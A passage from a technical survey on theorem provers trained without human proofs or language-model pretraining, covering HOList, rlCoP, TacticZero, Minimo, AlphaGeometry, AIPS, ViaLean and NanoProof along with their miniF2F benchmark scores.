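The 3.6-point difference amounts to about 116 theorems, or an odds ratio of 1.16. Given the size of the test set, the difference has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the choice of test theorems probably doesn't explain it. But Bansal and colleagues give only one score for each loop, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary between runs. It is also unclear how longer training would have changed the gap. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, overtook predecessors that had trained on them, but HOList training stopped after 8 million steps with the human-trained version still ahead.

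The loop without human proofs also beat the network trained only on human proofs, by 6.4 points. Some of this lead may come from a wider search. Paliwal and colleagues, who trained that network, tried the five highest-ranked tactics on each goal, whereas Bansal and colleagues considered up to 20 candidate steps. The two loops with exploration are easier to compare because they differ only in their training proofs.

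Network design mattered much more than human proofs did. In the earlier HOList paper, Bansal and colleagues trained a network that reads formulas as strings of symbols, and it reached 32.65% by imitation alone. The graph network, trained on the same human proofs, scored 17 points higher, nearly five times the drop from removing those proofs from the later loop. Even a network that ignored symbol order reached 37.98%.

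### Why the loop stalled without exploration

The stalled loop's 7.0% is barely more than HOL Light can prove without learning. In the HOList paper, Bansal and colleagues called HOL Light's built-in first-order prover once on each theorem, with no premises from the library, and proved 6.1%. They also noted that loops started without human proofs had learned worse networks in preliminary experiments.

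A shortage of initial data was part of the problem. Bansal and colleagues proved about 20% of the training theorems by combining the similarity score with randomly chosen tactics. When they used these proofs to start a loop without further exploration, the loop no longer stalled, but it still performed worse in the end than the one that explored throughout. Apparently the network needs continued exposure to premises that it would not select on its own.

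In another experiment, the network still learned to choose tactics, but the similarity score, which counts shared symbols, chose all the premises. This version proved 43% of the theorems cumulatively, against 64% for the full method. Learned tactics and the similarity score therefore account for about two thirds of the full method's result, and learning to select premises accounts for the rest.

With human proofs, exploration made almost no difference (59.5% without it, 59.9% with it). This makes sense if a network mainly learns from human proofs which premises matter, since exploration supplies that information when there are no human proofs.

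### What people still supplied

The loop still used the human theorem statements, their order, the library and the built-in tactics. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge this; they separate proposing statements from proving them, and address only the second. Many of the human statements are easy. If random tactics can prove a fifth of the training theorems, a loop has plenty to learn from before it reaches the hard ones.

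Human proofs also had a small indirect influence. Bansal and colleagues compared three versions of the similarity score, which differed in how they counted repeated symbols, and kept the one that best recovered the premises of human proofs. A choice among three options conveys very little information, but the best version found 15% of those premises in its top 16, while the worst found 6%.

HOList's tactics also limit the result because they accept existing theorems as arguments but not new expressions. A prover therefore cannot propose a number that satisfies an equation, or the kind of hint that GPT-f gave to Lean's tactic for inequalities. This makes choosing a move much simpler, but it leaves out inventing expressions, the skill for which Polu and Sutskever had the highest hopes of language models. Where a prover must invent expressions, going without human proofs could reduce performance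 by much more than 3.6 points.

### Two other provers that learned from their own attempts

Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues had built such a prover, rlCoP, a year earlier and described it in *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving* (2018). rlCoP works on 32,524 problems from the library of Mizar, another proof assistant, translated into first-order logic. Each problem comes with its own axioms, so rlCoP does not have to search a large library for premises.

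To prove a statement, rlCoP assumes its negation and searches for a contradiction. It builds a tree of statements, and a branch is finished when it contains both a statement and its negation. Suppose the prover has P(0), the rule that P(x) implies P(x + 1), and the negation of P(0). It can finish at once by matching P(0) with its negation, but it can also apply the rule forever, deriving P(1), P(2), P(3) and so on. Conventional provers avoid this by trying all short proofs before longer ones. Kaliszyk and colleagues removed that safeguard and let the program learn which steps don't help complete a proof.

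At each point, the search takes the step i with the highest value of

$$\frac{w_i}{n_i} + 2\,p_i\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}}$$

where n_i is how often the search has tried the step, w_i is the total reward from those tries, and N is the number of visits to the current point. The first term favors steps that have done well, and the second favors steps that the search has rarely tried. The factor p_i is a learned estimate of how promising the step is. A second learned estimate, of how likely a position is to lead to a proof, determines the rewards. After every round of attempts, the program retrains both estimates on the results. They come from decision trees that use hand-designed features, because the neural networks that Kaliszyk and colleagues tried were slower and not much better.

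They trained rlCoP on 90% of the problems and tested it on the other 3,252, with 200,000 inference steps for each:

| Prover | Test problems solved |
|---|---|
| Random steps | 431 |
| Tree search without learning | 804 |
| mlCoP, a conventional prover with the same rules | 1,143 |
| rlCoP, round 1 | 1,354 |
| rlCoP, round 5 | 1,624 |
| rlCoP, round 10 | 1,621 |

With the same number of steps, rlCoP's best round solved 42% more problems than mlCoP, and nearly all of the progress came in the first five rounds. The learned estimates make rlCoP about four times slower per step, but this doesn't explain the result. With 20 times as many steps, mlCoP still solved only 43% of the full collection, up from 36%, while rlCoP solved 50% of the test problems.

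But mlCoP is a relatively weak baseline. Kaliszyk and colleagues used only problems that stronger symbolic provers had already solved using many strategies and long time limits. Results on this collection therefore show that learning improved a simple prover a lot, but not that the improved prover beat the best ones.

*TacticZero* compares its prover with stronger baselines in HOL4, a close relative of HOL Light. The prover trains on theorem statements without their proofs and chooses among nine tactics. It also learns when to abandon a line of proof and return to an earlier one, instead of following a fixed search order. It receives a reward of 5 for a finished proof, or 15 if the theorem has been hard for it so far, and −5 for a failure. Training adjusts the network to make highly rewarded choices more likely.

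TacticZero proved 132 of 268 test theorems, or 49%, with ten seconds for each. Three leading symbolic provers, E, Vampire and Z3, proved 112 between them using a learned premise selector. The learned search order contributed to TacticZero's lead, since the same learned tactics with the best fixed search order proved 116.

TacticZero's lead over the symbolic provers is weaker evidence than it looks. TacticZero proved 71 theorems that the symbolic provers did not, and they proved 51 that it did not. If the two sides were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in twelve. The test also favored TacticZero, because its developers included only theorems known to be provable with its nine tactics. The results show more clearly that the two approaches complement each other, since together they proved 183 theorems, or 68%.

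Lamont, Norrish and colleagues (2024), in *BAIT*, later reran TacticZero on a slightly smaller set of theorems and got 43.0%. Replacing its formula encoder with a graph network raised this to 64.6%, so network design again made a very large difference. However, they had first trained the new encoder to predict which earlier theorems each library theorem depends on. Those dependencies come from human proofs, so the higher-scoring system did not learn entirely without them.

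### The missing comparison with language models

The closest that language models have come to HOList is filling in missing parts of formulas. *Mathematical Reasoning via Self-supervised Skip-tree Training* (2020) describes a language model trained only on the benchmark's formulas and tested on tasks such as completing an equation or supplying a missing assumption. In the LIME experiments on artificial strings, Wu and colleagues used the same tasks and raised accuracy at completing equations from 46.3% to 51.7%. Neither model had learned from ordinary text or had to prove the theorems.

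The gap in the literature has practical causes. A prover on HOList must choose one of 41 tactics and a list of existing theorems, while language models write tactics as free text. Lamont and colleagues found that all the learned provers they surveyed for HOL Light and HOL4 chose from a fixed set of tactics, while provers that write their own were common in Lean, Isabelle and Coq. They also decided against a full rerun of HOList's proof search because earlier work had needed 2,000 processors. A good score from a current language model would also be hard to interpret, because HOL Light's library and its proofs are public and the model has probably seen proofs of the test theorems.

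The HOL Light part of miniF2F would be a fairer test. It was incomplete when Zheng and colleagues released the benchmark, and they reported scores only for Lean and Metamath, but it has grown since. In *ITPEval*, Wu, George and Anandkumar (2026) collected 316 miniF2F problems that exist in HOL Light, Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq), but used them to test the translation of statements between systems. A researcher could run the HOList prover and a language model on the same 316 problems. The HOList prover would probably do badly, partly for lack of pretraining and partly because contest inequalities often need invented expressions that its tactics do not accept.

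The closest evidence so far on how well language models prove theorems in HOL Light comes from *s2n-bignum-bench*, by Rao, Lee and colleagues (2026). They gave GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model from early 2026, 2,284 theorems from Amazon's verification of its cryptographic code. The model proved 4.4% at medium effort and 5.3% at high effort. Two thirds of its answers were not valid HOL Light expressions. By contrast, Jiang and colleagues report that Seed-Prover had solved 243 of miniF2F's 244 test problems in Lean the year before.

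The test conditions were harsh. GPT-5.3-Codex saw each theorem's statement and one worked example, but not the relevant definitions. It had one attempt and could not run its proof to find and correct errors. A model with access to HOL Light would presumably do much better. The theorems also differ greatly from HOList's, since the hardest are about what machine code does to registers and memory. Still, the low score suggests that a language model's skill in Lean carries over poorly to a proof assistant with far less public code, at least without practice or feedback. An isolated prover trained in HOL Light would not have that handicap, but Rao and colleagues did not test one.

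## Training only on machine-generated problems in logic, arithmetic and geometry

The HOList prover that learned without human proofs still trained on theorems that people had chosen to state. A few groups have instead trained networks only on problems that a program generates from axioms or rules of deduction. In logic and arithmetic, provers trained this way improve, but so far they have proved little beyond textbook exercises. In plane geometry, one came close to the level of an IMO gold medalist. Google DeepMind later found that pretraining on other mathematics gave a geometry network no advantage. However, the geometry provers rely on a hand-built solver for much of each proof.

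### Random deductions from axioms

The simplest way to generate theorems is to make random deductions from axioms. *Training a First-Order Theorem Prover from Synthetic Data* (Firoiu, Aygün and colleagues, 2021) does this with ten sets of axioms from TPTP, a standard library of test problems for symbolic provers. The program works with clauses, which are statements of the form "A or B or not C", and combines them by resolution, a rule that cancels a statement against its negation. For example, resolution turns "x is not in A, or x is in B" and "x is not in B, or x is in C" into "x is not in A, or x is in C". After the first step, each deduction has to use the clause just derived. The program stops after 5 to 15 steps, depending on the axioms. The last clause, which must follow from the axioms, becomes the theorem.

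Completely random deductions tend to produce enormous clauses. The program therefore chooses a deduction that leads to a clause of s symbols with a probability proportional to

$$e^{-s/T}$$

where a small T strongly favors short clauses. For each set of axioms, Firoiu and colleagues looked for the T and the number of steps that made the theorems hardest for the symbolic prover E, while keeping their average length to 64 symbols at most.

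Like rlCoP, their own prover assumes the negation of a theorem and searches for a contradiction, but it does this by deriving new clauses. The number of possible clauses grows very quickly, so it matters which one the prover processes next. It prioritizes short clauses before training, and afterward uses a network that estimates whether a clause will appear in the finished proof. The network starts from random weights and is trained only on proofs the prover has found. Clauses used in a proof serve as positive examples, and an equal number of unused clauses as negative examples.

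With five minutes per problem, the untrained prover solved 42% of 606 human-written TPTP theorems, and the best of the trained provers solved 72%. Neither the generator nor the prover had been given any of these theorems before the test, so the network had evidently learned something about proving that applied beyond the generator's random deductions.

The test was fairly narrow. Firoiu and colleagues left out every set of axioms that needs equality, which most of mathematics uses constantly, and 85% of the test theorems come from geometry and field theory. Their generator can only produce theorems whose conclusion fits into a single clause. Theorems of this form make up 78% of the test set but only 4 of the 30 in number theory. On the generated theorems, the trained prover beat E and solved nearly all of them for most of the ten sets of axioms. It then had little left to learn from the generator,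 because the difficulty of the generated theorems was fixed.

### A prover that sets its own problems

A generator that improves along with the prover could keep supplying hard problems. Minimo, a system by Poesia and colleagues, applies this idea by using one small network both to write conjectures and to guide the search for proofs.

A network with random weights cannot write mathematics, so after each symbol the program works out which symbols could continue a well-formed statement and limits the network to those. The resulting statements are grammatical but usually false, such as 2 + 1 = 0. Later self-play systems avoid the problem of an untrained network by starting from a pretrained language model.

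Training consists of five rounds. In each round, Minimo writes 200 conjectures and searches for a proof of each, with up to 1,000 search steps. At first it proves only 10% to 20% of them. The failed searches are still useful, because a search that starts from a false conjecture derives true facts along the way. While trying to prove 2 + 1 = 0, for example, Minimo may derive 2 + 1 = 3. It then relabels that part of the search as a proof of 2 + 1 = 3, deletes the irrelevant steps, and adds the proof to the training data if the statement is new. Relabeling produces hundreds of true statements with proofs from failed searches.

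The program also grades every proved statement by how likely the current network was to find its proof. It labels the least likely 10% "hard" and the most likely 50% "trivial". The network learns to write statements that match a given label, so the program can prompt it for hard ones in the next round. Without relabeling, prompting for hard statements stopped working in all three of Minimo's domains (propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory), and the network drifted toward statements that were easy to prove.

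Poesia and colleagues tested Minimo on two sets of human-written theorems that it had not trained on. One set has 35 statements of propositional logic from Stephen Kleene's textbook *Introduction to Metamathematics*. The other has 10 levels of the Natural Number Game, which teaches beginners to prove facts of arithmetic in Lean. They chose levels that a player can solve directly from the axioms. Minimo's success rate rose on both sets as training went on. It proved four of Kleene's statements only after the last round, including the transitivity of "if and only if".

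The hardest arithmetic theorem they mention, which also needed the final network, is succ(n) + m = succ(n + m), where succ(n) is the number after n. The axioms say that n + 0 = n and n + succ(m) = succ(n + m). The proof uses induction on m. If m = 0, both sides equal succ(n). If the claim holds for m, then

$$\text{succ}(n) + \text{succ}(m) = \text{succ}(\text{succ}(n) + m) = \text{succ}(\text{succ}(n + m)) = \text{succ}(n + \text{succ}(m))$$

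The system found this proof by induction starting from only the axioms, but students learn it in their first hour with Lean.

The theorems Minimo generated became harder but not deeper. In group theory, its longest proof grew from 4 steps to 9, but the 9-step proof showed that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))), where e is the identity element. A person can see at once that both sides equal e. Poesia and colleagues attribute the lack of depth to Minimo having no library of earlier theorems to use as lemmas. It proves each theorem from the axioms, so the easiest way to make a problem harder is to make the statement longer. Proofs without lemmas can also be exponentially longer than proofs with them. The experiment used only 1,000 conjectures per domain, so it does not show how far the method could go with more computing.

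### Finding useful lemmas

Ota, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, gave a prover the means to build its own library. They work in propositional logic with three axioms, which hold for any formulas A, B and C:

- A → (B → A)
- (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))
- (¬A → ¬B) → (B → A)

The only other move is modus ponens, which derives Y from X and X → Y. Even A → A takes five moves in this system:

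1. Write down A → (B → A), which is the first axiom.
2. Write down A → ((B → A) → A), which is the first axiom with B → A in place of B.
3. Write down (A → ((B → A) → A)) → ((A → (B → A)) → (A → A)), a case of the second axiom.
4. Apply modus ponens to lines 2 and 3, which gives (A → (B → A)) → (A → A).
5. Apply modus ponens to lines 1 and 4, which gives A → A.

The prover makes up to seven moves per attempt. Whenever it has combined everything it wrote down into a single formula, that formula is a theorem, and the moves so far are its proof. As in Minimo, the theorem becomes training data even if the prover was trying to prove something else, and it becomes a goal for later attempts.

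After 25 rounds of this, the program picks lemmas from the theorems found. It first discards special cases, so that A → A stays and (A → B) → (A → B) goes. It then favors theorems that the prover has found but cannot reliably prove again. If the prover has aimed for a theorem n times and succeeded m times, its estimated success rate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{m+1}{n+2}$$

and the theorems with the lowest estimates become lemmas. The added constants guard against hasty conclusions. One failure in one attempt gives an estimate of 1/3, while eight failures in eight attempts give 1/10. Each lemma then counts as a single move, so seven moves can reach much further than before. Ota and colleagues repeated the whole process six times and ended with 38 lemmas.

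The prover found tens of thousands of theorems, among them 9 of 30 test problems from Kleene's book. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, solved about 7 of the 30 at its highest reasoning setting. A difference of two problems could easily be chance, and GPT-5 had one attempt at each problem, while the prover had made over a million moves in every generation. Ota and colleagues don't claim that their method is generally better than language models. The test is also weak evidence of mathematical ability, since a short truth table is enough to check whether any of these formulas is valid, and the difficulty is in writing the proof in such an awkward system.

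The lemmas did help language models. When Ota and colleagues added them to the prompt, GPT-4o and all the versions of GPT-5 they tested solved more problems. One problem that GPT-5 could solve only with the lemmas was A → (¬A → B). The lemma ¬A → (A → B) is the same statement with the two assumptions swapped, so in that case the library had nearly supplied the answer. But the proof also needed a second lemma that doesn't appear among the test problems and that few people would have thought to include:

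(A → (B → C)) → (D → ((A → B) → (A → C)))

The experiment compared prompts with and without lemmas, so it doesn't show whether these 38 are better than 38 that a logician would choose.

### AlphaGeometry

The strongest results without training on human-written problems come from geometry. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that combines a symbolic solver with a network of 151 million parameters. The network has the architecture of a language model, but it is knowledge-isolated because it starts from random weights and trains only on generated geometry problems, written in a formal language with a vocabulary of 757 tokens.

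The solver starts from the facts given in a problem and derives everything it can. One part applies geometric rules of the form "if these statements hold, so does this one". The other part writes each known relation between angles, lengths or ratios as a linear equation and solves the system by Gaussian elimination to find new relations. The two parts take turns until neither finds anything new, usually within seconds.

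Many olympiad problems require an extra point that the problem doesn't mention and the solver cannot add. Trinh and colleagues give the example of proving that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle ABC with AB = AC. The solver cannot prove this until someone adds D, the midpoint of BC, and then it finishes the proof immediately. During a search, the network only proposes such points. Each time the solver fails, the network proposes one and the solver tries again.

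The training data comes from running this process in reverse:

1. A program draws a random figure, for example a triangle with AB = AC and the midpoint D of BC.
2. The solver derives every fact it can about the figure, including the equality of the angles at B and C.
3. For each fact, the program traces back through the deductions to find which parts of the figure the proof needed.
4. If the proof needed a point that the statement of the fact does not involve, the program moves that point out of the problem and into the proof. Here it removes D from the problem.

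The network then trains on a problem without D and a proof that begins by constructing D. Trinh and colleagues generated 100 million different theorems with proofs this way, 9 million of which involve extra points.

The test set for AlphaGeometry was 30 IMO problems from 2000 to 2022. Its solver alone proved 14 of them. The solver proved 15 when GPT-4 suggested points to add to the diagram, 18 with hand-written heuristics, and 25 with a network trained only on machine-generated problems. An average gold medalist would have solved about 26. The network's suggestions led to ten more proofs than GPT-4's, but the network had trained on millions of problems, while GPT-4 had only instructions and a few examples to learn from.

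### Pretraining made no difference

A fairer comparison gives both networks the same geometry training. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compares two models with 3.3 billion parameters, both trained on the same generated geometry problems. One was a Gemini model that had already trained on public mathematical data, and the other started from random weights.

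The pretrained model made fewer prediction errors at first, but after 200 billion tokens of geometry the model trained from scratch had caught up. The two also did equally well on the test set, 50 problems covering all IMO geometry from 2000 to 2024. Chervonyi and colleagues got the same results when they translated the geometry data into English and when they replaced their small vocabulary with Gemini's large one.

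This is the only direct comparison of its kind in geometry, and it fits the pattern in the earlier ablations. In the Isabelle experiments, the benefit of pretraining shrank from 22 points to 3 as the formal data grew. AlphaGeometry 2 trained on about 300 million generated theorems, far more than any library of human proofs contains, and the benefit disappeared. In GPT-f, larger networks gained more from pretraining because the formal data ran out. AlphaGeometry 2 had enough data, and its smaller models did as well as the two with 3.3 billion parameters.

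However, the test could have missed a modest difference between the two models. The solver alone proves 16 of the 50 problems, and the system's formal language cannot express 6 others, so one model could outperform the other on only 28. Chervonyi and colleagues also don't report each model's score separately.

The two models suggested somewhat different points, so the final system uses both kinds. It runs several searches at once with different models, and the searches share the facts they prove. AlphaGeometry 2 solves 42 of the 50 problems. Some of its models had pretraining, so this is not the score of an isolated prover. A version with the original AlphaGeometry's setup, which presumably means a model trained from scratch, solved 38.

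### How much the solver contributes

Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, removed the network. They wrote a solver about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and had it try thousands of random sets of extra points. It solved 25 of the 30 IMO problems, as many as AlphaGeometry.

The full system, HAGeo, makes slightly better guesses about which points to add. It calculates the coordinates of the figure and looks for coincidences, such as three lines that meet at one point or a midpoint that lies on a circle. It adds these points six at a time and runs the solver again, up to 4,096 times per problem. HAGeo solves 28 of the 30 problems.

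| Solver | Source of extra points | Problems solved (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry, without algebra | None | 7 |
| AlphaGeometry | None | 14 |
| AlphaGeometry | GPT-4 | 15 |
| AlphaGeometry | Older hand-written heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | Isolated network | 25 |
| HAGeo | None | 15 |
| HAGeo | Random choice | 25 |
| HAGeo | New hand-written heuristics | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | None | 15 |
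| AlphaGeometry 2 | Several networks, some pretrained | 30 |

On their own, the three full solvers prove almost the same number of problems. HAGeo's speed lets it make many more guesses, and with enough guesses random points work as well as AlphaGeometry's learned ones. The original 30 problems are also fairly easy by olympiad standards, so Duan and colleagues collected 409 problems that users of a mathematics app had rated for difficulty. AlphaGeometry solved 43% of these, random points 50%, and HAGeo 64%, or 70% with four times as many attempts. AlphaGeometry's score understates what its network can do, because it ran with a much narrower search than in its original test and with its own slower solver. HAGeo solved only 2 of the 22 hardest problems.

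Duan and colleagues also found a mistake in one of AlphaGeometry's published proofs. Its solution to a 2020 IMO problem assumes without proof that three points lie on a line. Duan and colleagues suspect a programming error, and had an IMO gold medalist check their own proofs by hand. Lean's kernel would have rejected such a step. In AlphaGeometry, the same solver finds and checks the deductions, so a bug in it can go unnoticed.

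### Language models in geometry

Language models have since reached the same level as the specialized systems, with far less geometry training. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes InternGeometry, which is built on a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. InternGeometry reasons in ordinary language, proposes extra points and intermediate claims to a symbolic solver, and reads the solver's output, for up to 200 steps per attempt. With 256 attempts at each problem, it solved 44 of the 50 IMO problems. AlphaGeometry 2 had solved 42, and SeedGeometry, another specialized system, had solved 43.

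InternGeometry was trained on only 13,000 geometry problems, about 7,000 of them from human sources, compared with 300 million for AlphaGeometry 2. *Euclid-Omni* (Li, Bi et al., 2026) reports results competitive with the original AlphaGeometry's from a language model that needed orders of magnitude less training data. Pretraining seems to greatly reduce the amount of geometry data needed without raising scores much. This reduction matters less in geometry than it would elsewhere, because programs can generate an unlimited number of geometry problems.

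InternGeometry's lead of two problems over AlphaGeometry 2 probably has more to do with its solver than with language. InternGeometry solved every problem that AlphaGeometry 2 did, plus one each from 2018 and 2023. Chervonyi and colleagues had singled out those two as needing advanced techniques, such as inversion, that their solver lacked. Zhao and colleagues gave InternGeometry's solver a richer library of theorems. The six problems InternGeometry failed mostly involve calculations that no solver of this type can express.

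General models may no longer need a geometry solver. Chervonyi and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 solved none of the 50 problems on its own, but Ota and colleagues mention that later in 2025 a version of Gemini reached the gold-medal standard at the IMO, which covers more than geometry.

### Olympiad inequalities

Wei, Sun and Wang (2024), in *Proving Olympiad Algebraic Inequalities without Human Demonstrations*, tried a similar approach in algebra. Their system, AIPS, has a solver that uses six classical inequalities and dozens of rules for rearranging expressions. One of the six is that the average of non-negative numbers is at least as large as their geometric mean. The solver generated about 190,000 theorems in eight hours, and a city's mathematical olympiad used one of them as a problem.

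A problem from the 1997 USA Mathematical Olympiad shows how much a single step can contribute to a proof. The task is to prove that 1/(a³ + b³ + abc) + 1/(b³ + c³ + abc) + 1/(c³ + a³ + abc) ≤ 1/(abc) for positive a, b and c.

AIPS first applies Muirhead's theorem, one of its six inequalities, which implies that a³ + b³ is at least a²b + ab². Replacing the cubes in each denominator with the corresponding lower bound makes each fraction larger, and the first denominator becomes ab(a + b + c). AIPS then adds the three fractions and gets exactly 1/abc. The only real decision in this two-step proof is to use Muirhead's theorem.

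On 20 olympiad inequalities, the solver proved 4 when it tried moves in a fixed order and 7 when it preferred expressions with less nesting. It proved 6 when GPT-4 Turbo chose the moves. AIPS uses a network to choose which inequality to work on next. When the network had only learned to imitate the nesting rule, the solver again proved 7. After the network had also trained on about 1,000 generated problems, the solver proved 10.

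The network in AIPS builds on Llemma, a language model with 7 billion parameters already trained on mathematical text, so these results are not evidence for isolated provers, despite the title. The solver accounts for most of the score. Wei and colleagues did not test a version with random starting weights, so it is unclear how much of the improvement from 7 to 10 depends on Llemma's earlier training.

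### What separates geometry from the other domains

The number of possible moves matters less than what each move achieves. The logic of Ota and colleagues has only four moves at the start, yet its prover proved just 9 of 30 textbook theorems because each move accomplishes very little. In geometry, a single suggestion from the network lets the solver make hundreds of deductions. The solver's rules lead to a finite number of facts for a given set of points, so it can derive them all, leaving only the choice of which point to add. Wei and colleagues note that this isn't true of algebra, where an inequality can be rearranged forever.

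Random problems also resemble human ones much more closely in geometry. Trinh and colleagues compared their generated theorems with a collection of 231 textbook exercises, contest problems and famous theorems, and found nearly 20 matches. They found none of the 30 IMO problems among the generated theorems, but the network had learned enough from easier theorems to help solve them. Minimo's random group theory, by contrast, produced identities that nobody would ask about. Firoiu and colleagues point out that a problem such as factoring some large number can be short, hard and unlike any other, yet still be of no interest. They suggest rewarding a generator for theorems that are useful in later proofs.

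Machine-generated geometry problems resemble human-written ones partly because of human choices. The program that generates AlphaGeometry's random figures can construct centroids and the centers of various circles in one step, because geometers have long found these points interesting. Trinh and colleagues credit such steps for the well-known theorems in their data. Wei and colleagues likewise generated only inequalities with the kind of symmetry common in contest problems.

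The solver and its language contain even more human knowledge. AlphaGeometry's geometric rules come from earlier work by Chou and colleagues, who wrote 75 of them, and adding algebra doubled the number of IMO problems the rules could solve. People also chose which problems the language can express. The original version covered 66% of IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. Chervonyi and colleagues raised this to 88% by adding moving points and linear equations, but the language still lacks inequalities and three-dimensional figures. The 30-problem test includes only problems that the original language can express, so scores on it overstate how much of olympiad geometry the systems can solve.

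Lean can in principle express any mathematics, but when Hubert and colleagues prepared AlphaProof for the 2024 IMO, Lean's library lacked so many basic notions of plane geometry that they used AlphaGeometry 2 for the geometry problem.

Extending AlphaGeometry's approach to a new field would require a formal language, a way to generate random problems, a strong solver, and a method for tracing the solver's deductions back to their premises. Trinh and colleagues say each of these takes serious engineering, and in combinatorics even the formal language is at an early stage. Someone has to program each new technique into a geometry solver by hand, whereas a language model can learn one from a textbook.

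## Scores on miniF2F and harder benchmarks over time

Outside geometry, isolated provers are far behind those built on language models. On miniF2F, the best language-model provers solve nearly every problem, while the best symbolic prover solves half. No fully isolated prover with a trained network appears to have a published miniF2F score, so symbolic provers are the best available evidence of how isolated provers perform.

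### miniF2F since 2021

The scores below are for the 244 test problems in Lean. Jiang and colleagues collected most of the results for provers that learned from text. *Symbolic Search Is Not Exhausted* (Xu, 2026) compares several symbolic provers and introduces a new one, ViaLean. The latest score for a language model comes from *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

| Date | Prover | Isolation | Attempts per problem | Score |
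|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2021 | Tidy baseline | Full (symbolic) | 1 search | 18.0% |
| Sep 2021 | GPT-f | None (general web text) | 8 searches | 29.2% |
| May 2022 | HyperTree Proof Search | Partial (mathematics papers) | 64 searches | 41.0% |
| Jul 2024 | InternLM2-StepProver | None (language model) | 64 searches | 54.5% |
| Aug 2024 | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | None (language model) | 32 searches of 6,400 proofs | 63.5% |
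| Dec 2024 | HunyuanProver | None (language model) | 600 searches | 68.4% |
| Feb 2025 | BFS-Prover | None (language model) | Several search settings pooled | 73.0% |
| Apr 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | None (language model) | 8,192 proofs | 88.9% |
| Jul 2025 | Seed-Prover | None (language model) | No fixed number | 99.6% |
| Sep 2025 | HILBERT | None (two language models) | Up to 11,300 model calls | 99.2% |
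| 2026 | `grind` | Full (symbolic) | 1 call | 32.4% |
| Jun 2026 | Pythagoras-Prover | None (language model) | 2,048 proofs | 93.0% |
| Oct 2026 | ViaLean | Full (symbolic) | 1 search | 50.0% |
| Oct 2026 | NanoProof | Partial (web mathematics and code) | 16 searches | 50.8% |

Attempts are not comparable across rows, and the number of attempts per problem strongly affects the score. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL solves 50.0% of the problems with 32 attempts at each and 63.5% with about 205,000. The table is therefore more useful for following the two kinds of prover over several years than for ranking neighboring rows.

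### How ViaLean solves half the problems without a network

Like the tidy baseline, ViaLean applies tactics to open goals until none remain. It passes small goals to Mathlib's existing automation for arithmetic, simplification and rewriting. Xu's contribution is mostly how the program allocates a limited number of tries.

Some kinds of proof step produce many more candidates than others. A goal might allow 40 rewrites but only one argument by contradiction. If a program ranks all 41 together, it may run out of time before it reaches the contradiction. ViaLean sorts its candidates into families, such as rewriting, contradiction, case analysis and working backward from a known implication, and takes one from each family before taking a second from any. By default it considers at most 4 candidates per family and 32 in total.

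ViaLean also detects repeated goals, since different sequences of tactics often lead to the same one. It identifies a goal by its statement and hypotheses, ignoring variable names, and keeps a record of what it has already tried there, so a second route to the goal can reuse the earlier work.

Before choosing a move, the program tries out short sequences, by default up to three moves deep, and then restores the original state. Suppose a move replaces a goal of estimated difficulty c with m new goals whose average difficulty is c̄. The program values the move at

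$$V = \frac{c}{c + \bar{c} + 0.2(m-1)}$$

Replacing a goal of difficulty 1 with one goal of difficulty 0.5 gives a value of 0.67, while replacing it with two such goals gives 0.59. The last term in the denominator keeps the program from favoring moves that only break a goal into many small pieces.

ViaLean checks at every goal whether some hypothesis proves it, or would prove it under further conditions. Those conditions then become new goals. Lean's kernel checks every finished proof.

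Xu gives a score only for the complete system, so it is unclear how much each of these ideas contributes. Better tactics explain part of the progress since 2021. `grind`, a general-purpose tactic in recent versions of Lean, solves 79 problems in a single call, compared with 44 for the whole tidy search. ViaLean solves 122. Among symbolic tools outside Lean, the program verifier Dafny proves 38.9% of the problems, translated into its own language, without any proof text from the user. Isabelle's Sledgehammer proves 10.4% of the Isabelle versions.

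### How NanoProof reaches a similar score

NanoProof solves 124 problems, two more than ViaLean, using a network of 1 billion parameters and sixteen searches per problem. The network was first pretrained on 10 billion tokens of web mathematics and code, so this score is not evidence of what a prover can do without such text.

After training the network on the web text, Kripner and Straka trained it on human proofs from Mathlib. These proofs tend to be compact, and one command can contain a whole nested argument. Kripner and Straka wrote a program that breaks such commands into small steps and arranges them in a tree, with separate branches for goals that don't depend on each other. The program also records how deep the rest of the proof is at each point. It extracted 92,927 proof trees.

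As in AlphaProof, one network both proposes tactics and estimates how much of the proof remains, here as a depth from 1 to 64. For each goal, the search samples six tactics of up to 24 tokens each. Training rewards shallow proof trees, which encourages the prover to split a problem into independent parts instead of following one long chain of steps.

Much of the engineering prevents wasted effort. In one run, repeated suggestions left 32% of goals with fewer distinct tactics than intended. Forcing more variety in the first token of each tactic raised the validation score by 2 percentage points in short searches. In addition, 18% of otherwise valid tactics led back to a goal the search was already trying to prove, so the program discards such tactics.

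Successful proofs can also contain unnecessary tactics. NanoProof once used 30 tactics to prove that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i), and an automatic cleanup reduced them to three. The cleanup shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic, and the network then trained on the shorter versions.

During practice, the program picks theorems at the edge of the prover's ability more often than those the prover always solves or has never solved. After 45 hours of practice, three separate runs averaged 51.3% on the validation problems, with 0.4 points between the best and the worst. The prover needed considerably more search to reach 50.8% on the test problems. Either the validation problems are easier, or NanoProof's settings, which Kripner and Straka chose using the validation problems, suit those problems better.

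### The closest isolated prover with a network

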